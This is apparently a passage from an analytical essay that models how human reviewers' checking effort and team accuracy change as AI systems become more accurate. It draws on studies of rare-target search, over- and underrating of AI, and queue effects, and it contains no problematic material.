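The clinician whose chest X-ray readings Huang and colleagues use as an illustration fits this pattern. With the AI's output, average time per case fell by about a third, from 172.5 to 116.8. Their model attributes 106.7 of that 116.8 to checking, a step that didn't exist without the AI. The clinician agreed with the experts in 15 of the 38 cases with the AI and 17 without it, but a difference of two cases is too small to mean much.

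### When the AI shows where to look

An AI may also improve in ways that make each minute of checking more productive, such as by marking low-confidence figures or linking each claim to its source. People then have less reason to check because errors are rarer, but being able to find those errors more easily can be a reason to check more.

Lijo's model, in which each second of checking removes a constant share $b$ of the remaining errors, can show which effect is stronger.

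A reviewer who isn't yet checking starts only if the threshold $p_0$ falls below the AI's error rate. Since the threshold is inversely proportional to $b$, detection must speed up by a larger factor than the error rate falls. If the new AI makes half as many errors, she must be able to find them more than twice as fast.

For a reviewer who is already checking, the earlier formula for her best effort implies that small improvements raise it exactly when

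$$\text{percentage rise in } b \times \left(1 - \ln \frac{p}{p_0}\right) > \text{percentage fall in } p.$$

Just above the threshold, detection has to speed up by only slightly more than errors become rarer. When the AI's error rate is 1.65 times the threshold, detection has to speed up by twice as much. Once the error rate is more than 2.72 times the threshold, no gain in speed is enough, because she was already checking for long enough that faster detection mainly lets her finish sooner. (Lijo's corresponding figure was 2.8 because he also counts the time spent repairing errors.)

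The earlier recruiter has a stake of 800 seconds and finds 3% of the remaining errors each second. With a 96% accurate AI, she doesn't open the CV, and the team errs on 4% of applications. If a 97% accurate AI also marks the doubtful passages, and this lets her find errors three times as fast, she spends almost 9 seconds on each application and team error falls to 1.4%. If the AI then improves to 98% with the same markings, she spends 4 seconds and team error stays at 1.4%. At 99% she stops checking, and team error is 1%.

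Her effort rises and then falls, but the team never becomes less accurate. With the 75% AI, the same tripling in speed would instead cut her checking time from 60 seconds to 32.

There is some evidence that AI can speed up detection in this way. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports on people who correct the boxes that a model draws around objects in images. They were faster and more accurate when visual cues showed where the model was unsure of a box's position. The cues helped on difficult images with many competing boxes but not on easy ones, where annotators could already see what needed correcting. In Lijo's model, faster detection also reduces both time and errors well above the threshold. The result supports the idea that pointing to errors makes checking more productive, but it doesn't show effort rising.

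For long arguments, the AI can point out specific suspected errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) is based on the intuition that it can be easier to verify a suspected error than to discover one. In its system, one component searches a solution for errors, from its overall structure down to the details, and another discards those that are minor or imaginary. The system has found errors in published research papers that the papers' authors then confirmed. It is designed to reduce experts' workload by filtering out invalid solutions before they see them, so it may increase the effort an expert puts into each solution she reviews while reducing her total effort.

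Such help makes some errors easier to find than others. Marking the passages where the AI has low confidence doesn't help a reviewer find the mistakes it makes with high confidence, and a reviewer who checks only the marked passages will miss them. The model doesn't capture this difference because its constant $b$ makes all errors equally easy to find.

### Telling the patterns apart in data

A study that makes only one comparison can easily miss half of the pattern. In the example of the rare condition, comparing no AI with a 78% accurate AI would show inspections rising from zero to 25% of cases, while comparing the 78% AI with a 95% accurate one would show them falling from 25% to 9.5%. Both findings would be correct. Dell'Acqua's experiment included recruiters without an AI as well as recruiters with AIs at two levels of accuracy, so time spent per CV can be compared across all three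 groups.

The comparison also needs a definition of effort. With the AI, the clinician's checking time rose from zero, while total time per case fell by a third. A study that recorded only one of these times would show effort rising or falling, depending on which one it recorded.

If effort rises because the AI has drawn attention to an unlikely condition, the extra effort should go to flagged cases, mostly for conditions that reviewers would otherwise have dismissed. If effort rises because errors have become easier to find, reviewers should also catch a larger share of the errors present per minute of checking. Analyzing common and rare conditions together could hide the rise completely, because effort on the common ones falls from the start.

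Effort per case and total effort can move in opposite directions. In the entropy version of the example, the reviewer's effort on each flagged case peaks when the AI is 95% accurate, because a flagged case is then as likely to have the condition as not. Her total effort peaks earlier, at about 92%, because the number of flagged cases falls as accuracy rises. As accuracy rises from about 92% to 95%, she puts more effort into each flagged case but less effort in total.

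When an AI looks for errors in people's work, reviewers' effort can instead rise as the AI improves. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates an AI that flags payment errors in the main US food assistance programme. The simulation assumes that 80% of flags are real errors, however many errors the AI detects. For every 100 detectable errors, an AI that detects 60% produces 75 flags to review, and one that detects all of them produces 125. Each flag takes the same amount of work to review, so the total work rises by two thirds. With this extra work, the number of jurisdictions that reach the simulation's target rises from 17 to 21 when reviewers look only at flagged cases.

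Chen and colleagues recommend that audits of AI systems record follow-up tests, searches and reviews of records as well as final decisions. To separate these patterns, an audit would also need to record which cases the AI flagged and include cases that reviewers chose not to examine.

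## When saved time goes to other cases, and when the AI is overrated

When a reviewer has a backlog, checking one CV leaves her less time for the others. A better AI makes her time on the next CV more productive, because that CV is now more likely to be judged correctly with little work from her. She then has two reasons to check the current CV less, since the AI is less likely to have made an error on it and she can achieve more by moving on.

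### The price of a minute

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with a fixed number of hours and an endless supply of identical projects. Each project takes her a set-up time $t_0$. The AI then attempts it and succeeds with probability $1 - \exp(-A)$, where $A$ measures the AI's capability, so the AI error rate is $\exp(-A)$. She reviews the output for a time $t$, and if it is wrong she puts it right with probability $1 - \exp(-t)$. The project therefore succeeds with probability

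$$1 - \exp(-A - t).$$

This is the exponential detection function again, with time measured in units long enough to catch 63% of the errors. When a second of checking had a fixed price, that function kept team accuracy exactly flat. Here the price isn't fixed. In each unit of time the worker completes $1/(t + t_0)$ projects, so her output, counted in successes per unit of time, is

$$\frac{1 - \exp(-A - t)}{t + t_0}.$$

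A little more review raises the current project's chance of success by $\exp(-A - t)$ per unit of time. The same time spent on other projects would produce successes at her average rate, which is the fraction above. She should stop reviewing when the two are equal, and that condition simplifies to

$$t + t_0 + 1 = \exp(A + t).$$

The gain from a little more review, $\exp(-A - t)$, is also the probability that the project still fails. So at her best review time, the failure rate equals the number of successes per unit of time, and both are $1/(t + t_0 + 1)$. If output rises by 0.05 successes per unit of time, the failure rate rises by five percentage points.

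Qi and Wang prove that output does rise with the AI's capability if the worker knows how capable it is, since she could always keep her review time as it was. Her best response is to review less, which means that accuracy per case, $1 - 1/(t + t_0 + 1)$, falls until she stops reviewing altogether. With a set-up time of 1:

| AI capability $A$ | AI accuracy | Review time | Accuracy per case | Successes per unit of time | Failures per unit of time |
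|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.15 | 68% | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 26% | 0.69 | 63% | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.36 | 58% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 0.69 | 50% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the AI is more accurate than in the last row, she reviews nothing, so accuracy per case rises with the AI's accuracy. It returns to 68% only when the AI alone is 68% accurate.

Qi and Wang use the term "AGI regime", after artificial general intelligence, for the range where review has stopped, and describe it as the ideal in which the AI needs no help. The name is misleading because the worker stops reviewing when starting another project is a better use of her time, which can happen even with a very bad AI if set-up is quick. Review stops when the AI's accuracy reaches $t_0/(1 + t_0)$, which is 50% in this example and would be 9% with a set-up time of 0.1.

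A longer set-up gives more familiar numbers. Suppose the recruiter who finds 3% of the remaining errors each second must first spend five minutes setting up each case, which is a $t_0$ of 9. She reviews for 34 seconds with the 75% AI and 15 seconds with the 85% AI. Accuracy per case falls from 90.9% to 90.4%, while correct decisions rise from 9.8 to 10.3 an hour. When every case takes a long time to set up, the few seconds she saves on review leave time for very little extra work, so she has less reason to skimp.

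### Which measure an institution should care about

In Qi and Wang's model, a worker gets 1 for a success and nothing for a failure, so a failed project is no worse than one she never started. That assumption suits some work, and there successes per hour are the right measure. A sales team drafting offers loses little by sending a few bad ones, and people waiting for benefits may prefer an office that makes slightly more mistakes but reaches them this year.

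Where a wrong answer is worse than no answer, the failures column matters too. Going from no AI to the 50% AI in the table adds 0.18 successes and 0.35 failures per unit of time, so the institution is worse off if a failure does more than about half as much harm as a success does good. For the recruiter's employer, the better AI adds 0.53 correct decisions and 0.11 wrong ones an hour, so the employer is worse off only if a wrong decision does more than 4.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

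A worker who takes the harm from failures into account reviews for longer, but her accuracy still falls as the AI improves. If each failure does four times as much harm as a success does good, her best review time satisfies $t + t_0 + 1 = \exp(A + t)/5$. With a set-up time of 1, she is right in 96% of cases without an AI. She stops reviewing when the AI's accuracy reaches 90%, so her accuracy is then 90% too.

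In other jobs there are no further cases to move on to. Dell'Acqua's recruiters each had 44 applications to review, however fast they worked, and a hospital has only its own patients' scans to read. When the number of cases is fixed, lower accuracy per case means fewer correct decisions, because there are no extra cases to make up for it.

Total errors can also grow while accuracy per case improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output where mistakes are very serious, gives the example of an agency that approves applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half, and that total matters more than the error rate to the people exposed to what the agency approves.

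### When the work is limited, or comes back

In *Queue & AI*, tasks arrive at a given average rate, so the team can't do more work than comes in. Its reviewers follow the rule described earlier: they pass drafts below a risk cutoff unread, and review time for the rest grows with the logarithm of the risk. The cutoff is proportional to the harm from delaying the tasks waiting behind, which climbs steeply as the team nears its capacity. More review lengthens the queue, which raises the cutoff and so reduces review. The paper gives an example with two mixes of drafts. In the first, most drafts carry a moderate risk, and the cutoff settles at 11%. In the second, risky drafts are more common, the team is busier, and the cutoff settles at 33%. *Queue & AI* warns that reviewers let the most through when drafts are at their worst.

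The same example, in reverse, describes a team replacing a bad AI with a better one. By the paper's formulas, the AI is wrong on about 69% of drafts in the risky mix and about 40% in the other. With the better AI, the queue shortens, so each minute of review holds up fewer waiting drafts. Average review time then *rises*, from about 0.36 to 0.53 hours per draft, and team error falls from about 31% to 9%. The opposite happens in Qi and Wang's model because the saved time always goes to another project, whereas here the flow of work is fixed and some of that time goes back into checking.

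A fixed flow is a strong assumption, though, because people tend to produce more drafts when drafting takes less effort. The number of reviewers can also affect the flow. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (Zhou, Zhang and Peng, 2026) reports simulations in which a larger pool of experts led to more requests for a diagnosis before anyone attempted a repair. A manager who sizes the team by past requests may therefore underestimate how much checking people would ask for if it were easier to get.

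*Queue & AI* also follows what happens to errors that escape. They return to the same team as rework, which Qi and Wang leave out. Adding it to their model changes the result. Suppose that a failed project comes back and takes a time $D$ to put right. Every project then succeeds in the end, after an average time of

$$t_0 + t + D\exp(-A - t),$$

and the worker gets the most done by making this as short as possible. She should review until the remaining error rate, $\exp(-A - t)$, is $1/D$. The AI's capability has dropped out, so accuracy on the first pass stays flat as the AI improves. If a wrong decision takes the recruiter ten minutes to repair, she lets through errors on 5.6% of cases with any AI that is less than 94.4% accurate. The fall in accuracy per case came from assuming that failures take up nobody's time.

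Escaped errors often take up other people's time instead of the team's. If they reach customers, auditors or another department, the team's own records leave out the repairs, and its reviewers have the same incentives as Qi and Wang's worker. *Queue & AI* warns that AI then looks artificially cheap.

Even when the team handles the repairs itself, average time per task is a poor guide to how well it is coping. In one of the paper's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but 15% of the outputs fail later and need another two hours and twenty minutes on average. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. Yet if fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, tasks wait longer on average before work starts than they did without AI, because an occasional long repair delays the tasks queued behind it. Above that rate, the time saved outweighs these delays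 and the average wait is shorter with AI.

AI can stop an overloaded team's queue from growing only if reviewing its output and doing the expected rework takes less time than doing the task by hand, and only if the team gives it enough tasks. With the same figures and 1.1 tasks arriving per hour, the team must give it at least 61% of them. Huang and colleagues find that when time limits are too tight for workers to do a task by hand, those who are poor at checking give it to the AI and don't check the output, even if they would have preferred to do it themselves.

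### Overrating the AI

All of this assumes that the worker knows how good the AI is, an assumption Qi and Wang drop. They split capability into the AI's scale, which a worker can roughly infer from the model's version or price, and a factor for how well scale translates into success at her task, which she can easily misjudge. She therefore believes that capability is some fixed multiple of the true $A$. She chooses her review time based on this belief, but her output still depends on the true $A$.

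If the multiple is 2, she takes the AI's error rate to be the square of what it is. An AI that is wrong 71% of the time seems to her to be wrong 50% of the time. If it is one half, she takes the error rate to be the square root. The table gives successes per unit of time, again with a set-up time of 1:

| AI accuracy | Accuracy as the overrater sees it | Output with correct beliefs | Output if she doubles $A$ | Output if she halves $A$ |
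|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| 18% | 33% | 0.351 | 0.338 | 0.349 |
| 26% | 45% | 0.372 | 0.323 | 0.367 |
| 29% | 50% | 0.382 | **0.293** | 0.376 |
| 39% | 63% | 0.424 | 0.393 | 0.406 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.452 |

The overrater gains from the first improvements in the AI. Then she cuts her review so quickly that the extra projects no longer make up for the extra failures, and her output drops below what she managed without AI. Her output is lowest when she stops reviewing. After that she has no review left to cut, so she gets the full benefit of each further improvement.

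Qi and Wang prove that this happens at any set-up time if the worker overrates the AI enough. With a set-up time of 1, output falls over some range once the multiple passes about 1.4, and falls below the human-only level once it passes about 1.8. For the recruiter with five minutes of set-up, the multiples are about 1.5 and 1.8. At the higher one, she stops reviewing an AI that is 72% accurate because she thinks it is 90% accurate, which is a large but plausible mistake.

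However, this result depends on how the worker overrates the AI. If she overrates it by a fixed multiple, she is right about a useless AI and becomes more wrong as it improves. If the recruiter instead always thinks errors are half as common as they are, she still reviews too little, but her output rises with every improvement. It would fall only if she thought errors were less than about a fifth as common as they are. So a workforce that is steadily a bit too optimistic gets less out of its AI, but only one whose optimism grows faster than the AI improves risks a fall in output. The model doesn't show which kind of workforce is more common.

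Qi and Wang give several reasons why experience may not correct either mistake. The same model does well on some tasks and badly on others, so feedback is noisy, and a new model often arrives before people have learned how good the last one was. Feedback is also selective, because people often find out whether the AI was right only when they followed it. A reviewer who has stopped checking no longer finds errors herself, and if the consequences fall on other people, she gets no sign that she should start checking again.

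People can misjudge the time an AI saves as well as its accuracy. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate how much time and effort AI saves them on simple tasks. In Qi and Wang's model, if a worker underestimates how long the next project will take to set up, she overvalues her time and reviews too little, even if she knows the AI's error rate exactly.

Overrating the AI also does harm in the model where workers can do the task by hand. Huang and colleagues suppose that workers believe an AI with 65% accuracy is right 70% of the time. More workers then hand over work they should have kept, and the range of workers whose quality falls widens. If workers instead believe the AI is right 60% of the time, fewer of them use it at all, so both that range and the range of workers who improve narrow.

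### When underrating helps

In Qi and Wang's model, underrating the AI slows the gains from a better AI but never reverses them. Someone who underrates the AI reviews for longer than is best for her output. When the AI improves, each project is more likely to succeed, and she also cuts her review time, bringing it closer to the best level. Both changes raise output.

The worker who halves $A$ raises her accuracy per project from 68% without an AI to 73% with the 50% AI, while a correctly informed worker's accuracy drops from 68% to 50%. The sceptical worker spends more than enough time reviewing each project to keep her accuracy from falling, but she gets to fewer projects as a result.

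An employer may even prefer its workers to be slightly sceptical of the AI. Qi and Wang assume that the firm pays for each use of the AI and the worker doesn't, so the firm wants fewer projects and more review on each than the worker does. By their formulas, if using the AI on a project costs 10% of what a success earns, profit is highest when workers think the error rate is 11% higher than it is, say 33% when it is really 30%. More scepticism than that lowers profit, and overrating the AI always does.

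In Theorem 2, Dell'Acqua makes the stronger claim that a recruiter who underrates the AI's precision makes more accurate decisions with it. His proof uses a candidate whose score is just decisive enough for a well-informed recruiter to follow the AI without examining the candidate. A recruiter who underrates the AI is less sure, so she examines the candidate. Examining always gives the right answer, so doing more of it cannot make her less accurate.

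As Dell'Acqua himself notes, this rules out cases in which the AI knows better than the recruiter. How much that matters is easy to see in his model if half the candidates are good, effort costs 0.1 and the AI is in fact 85% accurate. The last column assumes, as before, that examining a candidate gives the right answer nine times in ten, whatever the AI's score was:

| AI accuracy the recruiter believes in | Team accuracy if examining is always right | Team accuracy if examining is right 90% of the time |
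|---|---|---|
| 85% (correct) | 98.4% | 92.7% |
| 75% | 99.8% | 93.5% |
| 60% | 100% | 90.4% |
| 50% (useless) | 100% | 90.0% |

With perfect effort, the lower the recruiter's opinion of the AI, the better the team does. With imperfect effort, a little scepticism still helps, because effort is unpleasant, so a well-informed recruiter examines fewer candidates than would be best for accuracy. But a lot of scepticism hurts, because she re-examines candidates on whom the AI was 95% sure and replaces its verdict with her own, which is right only 90% of the time.

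Underrating the AI can improve accuracy even when people check its answers imperfectly, provided that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one. In Qi and Wang's model, review misses many errors but never introduces any, and accuracy per case rises with scepticism. The condition fails when people overrule good advice.

Theorem 2, like the proof of Theorem 1, requires that the shares of good and bad candidates each exceed the cost of effort. Otherwise a recruiter who distrusts the AI may examine fewer candidates.

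In the earlier example of a condition that affects 5% of cases, a reviewer with a 78% accurate AI inspects the flagged cases, and the team is right 98.9% of the time. If she thinks the AI is only 75% accurate, she ignores every flag and is right 95% of the time.

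## Rare errors are harder to catch even for a reviewer who tries

The recruiter in the earlier examples finds 3% of the remaining errors each second, whether the AI is wrong about one application in four or one in fifty. But psychologists have good evidence that people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare.

A low AI error rate could therefore raise the miss rate in two ways. The reviewer chooses to check less, as in the basic model, and a given amount of checking may also become less effective, which is a matter of perception rather than choice. To allow for both, write the miss rate as $m(e, p)$, so that

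$$\text{team error} = p \times m(e, p).$$

Suppose the AI's error rate falls by 1%. Let $\beta$ be the percentage by which the miss rate rises if her effort stays the same, and $\gamma$ the further percentage by which it rises because she checks less. For small improvements, team accuracy falls when

$$\beta + \gamma > 1.$$

In the models so far, $\beta$ is zero, so team accuracy falls only if reduced effort outweighs the whole improvement. If $\beta$ is 0.3, reduced effort has to outweigh only 70% of that improvement.

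A $\beta$ above 1 would also invalidate the earlier argument that a better AI can't hurt a well-informed reviewer, because if she kept checking as before, she would miss more errors than with the worse AI.

### Experiments on rare targets

In the best-known study, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner in 2005 asked people to look for targets in displays somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found it with letters, driving hazards, baggage images and mammograms.

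The miss rate rose about fourfold, but targets became fifty times rarer, so people missed 35 targets per 1,000 displays when targets were common and 3 when they were rare. Over that range, $\beta + \gamma$ averages about 0.37, well below 1.

Studies of vigilance, in which people watch for occasional signals over a long period, had already found that people miss a larger share of the signals when they are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals soon disappear, whereas screeners look at an image until they choose to move on. Someone reviewing an AI's report can also keep looking until they choose to move on.

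*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) tested whether people fail to see the rare targets they miss. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. They missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 19% when one in ten did and 31% when one in fifty did. But half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 4%, 10% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that many misses happen because people get used to pressing "absent" and press it before they can stop themselves.

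They doubted that such slips matter in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray instead of under three seconds. They also cited a 2003 study by Gur and colleagues, which found that prevalence did not significantly affect how accurately readers detected disease.

Six years later, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a large effect among radiologists at work. Over nine months they inserted 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, where about 1% of cases then had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

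The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the gap, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. But the laboratory readers had nearly two minutes per case and nothing else to do. Without reading times from the clinic, we can't tell whether the radiologists there spent less time on each case or noticed less in the same time.

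The effect may be even stronger for very rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. But the rare items were different from the common ones, so some may have been harder to recognise.

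### Which part is a choice

*Signal detection theory* measures separately how well people can tell two things apart and how readily they say "yes". Suppose each output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, and outputs with errors tend to make her more suspicious. Her *sensitivity*, $d'$, is the difference between her average suspicion of wrong outputs and of correct ones, measured in standard deviations. Her *criterion* is how suspicious she must be before she calls an output wrong. With a higher criterion, she misses more errors but raises fewer false alarms.

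Reviewers are often right to raise their criterion when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 2 and considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. If half the outputs are wrong, she misses 16% of the errors with her best criterion. If a tenth are wrong, her best criterion is higher and she misses 54% of the errors, but she misjudges only 7% of all outputs. With the old criterion she would have misjudged 16%, mostly by rejecting correct ones.

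The model with entropy costs already includes this response to rarity, but whether the response is rational depends on how bad each mistake is. If 0.3% of mammograms show cancer, a radiologist who considers a missed cancer about 330 times as bad as a false alarm should use the same criterion as if half the scans showed cancer and both mistakes were equally bad.

Quitting a search earlier fits the effort model, with effort measured as the seconds spent on a single display. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that target prevalence changed people's criterion and how soon they gave up, but not their sensitivity. If those were the only effects, the models in which the reviewer chooses her effort and her criterion would not need to include a change in perception. Slips of the hand are harder to classify because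 nobody chooses to make them, but they come from answering quickly, which is partly a choice.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to get people to miss fewer rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only thing that helped was adding short periods in which targets were common and people got feedback, and this also increased false alarms. The failure of forced slowing suggests that quitting too early isn't the only reason people miss rare targets, but Fleck and Mitroff object that people who had to slow down may have just waited before starting to search.

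Other experiments have people search for a common and a rare target at the same time, so tiredness, slips and early quitting should affect both. People still miss the rare target more often, and *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* confirms this for displays that keep changing. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) uses eye tracking and rapid sequences of images, and attributes part of the problem to perception. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also rejects early quitting as the explanation for moving displays.

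Even these designs don't fully remove choice, because a searcher can decide to look mainly for the common target. Mitroff describes players as giving very rare items low priority, which may well be the best use of their attention. Motivation and reward also reduce the low-prevalence effect, although *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that prevalence influenced people more than reward did. However, one of the mammography researchers writes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over the effect. Most likely, $\beta$ is above zero but smaller than an estimate based on raw miss rates alone, because those rates also include the effects of people's choices.

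Feedback also affects how people respond to rarity. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people dots ranging from blue to purple. As blue dots became rarer, people called fewer ambiguous dots blue if they learned after each answer whether they were right, and more if they didn't. Reviewers of AI output seldom get such immediate feedback, so they might become more suspicious as errors become rarer, and spoil more correct outputs. But Fleck and Mitroff's participants got no feedback either, and they still missed more of the rare tools. One difference is that they were told on screen when tools would be rare.

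### Adding rarity to the recruiter's choice

In the study *How did I miss that?*, people searched for two kinds of target at once, specific objects and any member of a category. They missed 23% of the category targets when these made up half of all targets, and 37.5% when they made up a fifth.

Suppose people looked equally long in both conditions and, like the recruiter, found a constant share of the remaining targets each second. That share must then have fallen by a third when the category targets became 2.5 times rarer, since $\ln 0.375 / \ln 0.23$ is 0.67. The AI's errors also become 2.5 times rarer when the recruiter moves from the 75% AI to a 90% AI. If her detection rate falls by a third too, she finds 2% of the remaining errors each second instead of 3%. Her stake is still 800 seconds.

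| AI | Does she adjust her effort? | Does rarity slow her detection? | Time per CV | Errors missed | Team error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | – | – | 60 s | 17% | 4.2% |
| 90% | No | No | 60 s | 17% | 1.7% |
| 90% | Yes | No | 29 s | 42% | 4.2% |
| 90% | No | Yes | 60 s | 30% | 3.0% |
| 90% | Yes | Yes | 24 s | 62.5% | 6.3% |

With the more accurate AI, team error would be lower than with the 75% AI if the recruiter only detected errors more slowly, and the same if she only put in less effort. Together, the two effects raise team error by half. She checks for even less time than she would if errors were as easy to find as before, because each second of checking now achieves less. If she doesn't realise that her detection has slowed, she checks for 29 seconds, and team error is 5.6%.

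In this borderline case, team error is $c/(R\,b)$, so it rises whenever $b$, her speed of detection, falls. If rarer errors are even slightly slower to detect, team accuracy therefore declines where it would have stayed flat. Slower detection can also make a better AI lower team accuracy in cases where it used to raise it. If each second of checking is more tiring than the last, team error is $k e/(R\,b)$, which rises whenever $b$ falls by a larger percentage than her effort $e$ does.

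The reviewer also stops checking sooner. If she detects errors at a rate of 2% per second, she stops when the AI is 93.75% accurate instead of 95.8%, and even earlier if her detection slows further as the AI improves. In either case, the AI alone must be 95.8% accurate before the team does as well as it did with the 75% accurate AI.

The slowdown was measured in people searching pictures for everyday things, so its size in any real review is a guess. If people in that study also paid less attention to the rarer category, the example exaggerates the perceptual part of the slowdown.

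### When the rare target is the AI's mistake

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) set the accuracy of a simulated AI and measured how many of its errors people caught. Participants judged whether an image contained a perfect T among similar shapes. The AI drew a box around any shape it identified as a T, but it could miss a T, box the wrong shape, or do both. In the main experiment, 208 people each saw 120 images.

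| AI accuracy | Caught when the AI overlooked a T | Caught when it boxed a wrong shape and there was no T | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 94% | 91% |
| 80% | 67% | 97% | 93% |
| 90% | 52% | 89% | 96% |

People caught fewer errors with the 90% accurate AI, but team accuracy still rose. As AI accuracy increased from 50% to 95%, team accuracy rose from 87% to 97%. A separate group who worked without an AI found about 74% of the Ts. The missing box apparently discouraged people from searching.

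Reaction times suggest that both effects occurred. To catch a wrong box, people only had to look at the letter inside it. In a follow-up experiment, those who accepted wrong boxes answered faster than those who caught them, so they probably hadn't looked. When the AI overlooked a T, people took about as long whether they found it or not, so those who missed it seem to have searched and failed.

The evidence that rarity itself raised the miss rate is weaker. In the main experiment, each person working with the 90% AI saw only four images in which the AI overlooked a T. The follow-up experiments, with less experienced participants, gave mixed results. When two thirds of the AI's errors were overlooked Ts, people caught 46% of the overlooked Ts with the 70% AI and 26% with the 90% AI. But when two thirds were wrong boxes, people caught 58% of the wrong boxes with the 70% AI and 89% with the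 90% AI.

How many errors people catch may depend on how accurate they believe the AI is, as well as on how often it is wrong. Among people with the 50% AI, those who overestimated its accuracy caught 67% of its errors, while those who judged it correctly caught 85%. The AI was equally unreliable for both groups, which suggests that belief and effort explain the difference. But missing errors could also cause the overestimate, because someone who overlooks an AI's errors will think it makes few.

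In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of first impressions on 2,784 people who checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. People handled the last seven figures the same way whether the first three were all correct or all incorrect. However, every participant saw four incorrect figures among those seven, so errors never became rare.

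Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label data missed more targets when targets were rarer. Pooling their judgments usually reduced misses, but in one experiment, with targets in 10% of cases, it increased them. If nine people each independently miss 55% of errors, their majority vote misses 62%. An organisation that acts on any single objection avoids this, but it also acts on every reviewer's false alarms.

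### The errors that remain

As an AI improves, the kinds of errors it makes may also change. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. They spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not, so their mistakes didn't come simply from rushing.

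Suppose an AI gets 20% of figures wrong, half through wrong digits and half by misapplying the rules. A reviewer who checks everything misses 18% of the digit errors and 69% of the rule errors, so the team's error rate is 8.7%. A better AI makes no digit errors but just as many rule errors, which halves its error rate to 10%. If the reviewer still checks everything, the team's error rate falls only to 6.9%.

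Removing the easy errors can't make the team less accurate while the reviewer keeps checking, but it gives her much less reason to check. Suppose a check costs her 5% of her stake. With the old AI, each check caught an error 11.3% of the time, so checking was worthwhile. With the new AI, a check catches an error only 3.1% of the time, so she stops checking and team error rises to 10%. If the new AI had instead halved both kinds of error, a check would have caught one 5.7% of the time. She would have kept checking, and team error would have fallen to about 4.4%.

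Even with the same reviewer effort, a more accurate AI could make the team less accurate if it made a greater number of subtle errors than the old one, for example by giving a plausible wrong figure where the old AI gave an obviously absurd one. If an AI that got digits wrong in 20% of cases were replaced by one that misapplied rules in 10%, team error would rise from 3.6% to 6.9%.

An AI that marks its uncertain outputs makes the errors among them easier to catch, because errors are no longer rare there. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and reviewers miss errors at the rates Fleck and Mitroff measured without the correction key. If all outputs look alike, reviewers miss 19% of the errors, and team error is 1.9%. Now suppose the AI marks a sixth of its outputs, and that half of the marked outputs and 2% of the others are wrong. Reviewers miss 10% of the errors in the marked outputs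 and 31% of those in the rest, so team error falls to 1.35%. The unmarked outputs then contain a sixth of the AI's errors but nearly two fifths of the errors reviewers miss.

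## What it costs to keep reviewers checking

As the recruiter's example showed, a fall in team accuracy is a real loss only if errors do enough harm to people other than the reviewer.

### Whose loss counts

In the basic model's worked example, the reviewer has a stake of 1 and an effort cost of $0.1e^2$. Replacing the 80% accurate AI with a 90% accurate one raised team error from zero to 5% and cut her effort cost from 0.1 to 0.025.

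If an error does 1 unit of harm and the reviewer bears all of it, the AI's improvement lowers the combined loss from errors and effort from 0.1 to 0.075. If an error does 5 units of harm and she bears a fifth of it, the improvement raises the combined loss from 0.1 to 0.275. The break-even point is 1.5 units of harm, so this particular improvement increases the combined loss if she bears less than two thirds of the harm.

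With 5 units of harm, the combined loss keeps rising until the AI is 89% accurate, and it doesn't return to 0.1 until the AI is 97.8% accurate. A small gap matters much less. With 1.1 units of harm, moving from an AI that is 80% accurate to one that is 81% accurate raises the combined loss by only 0.0007.

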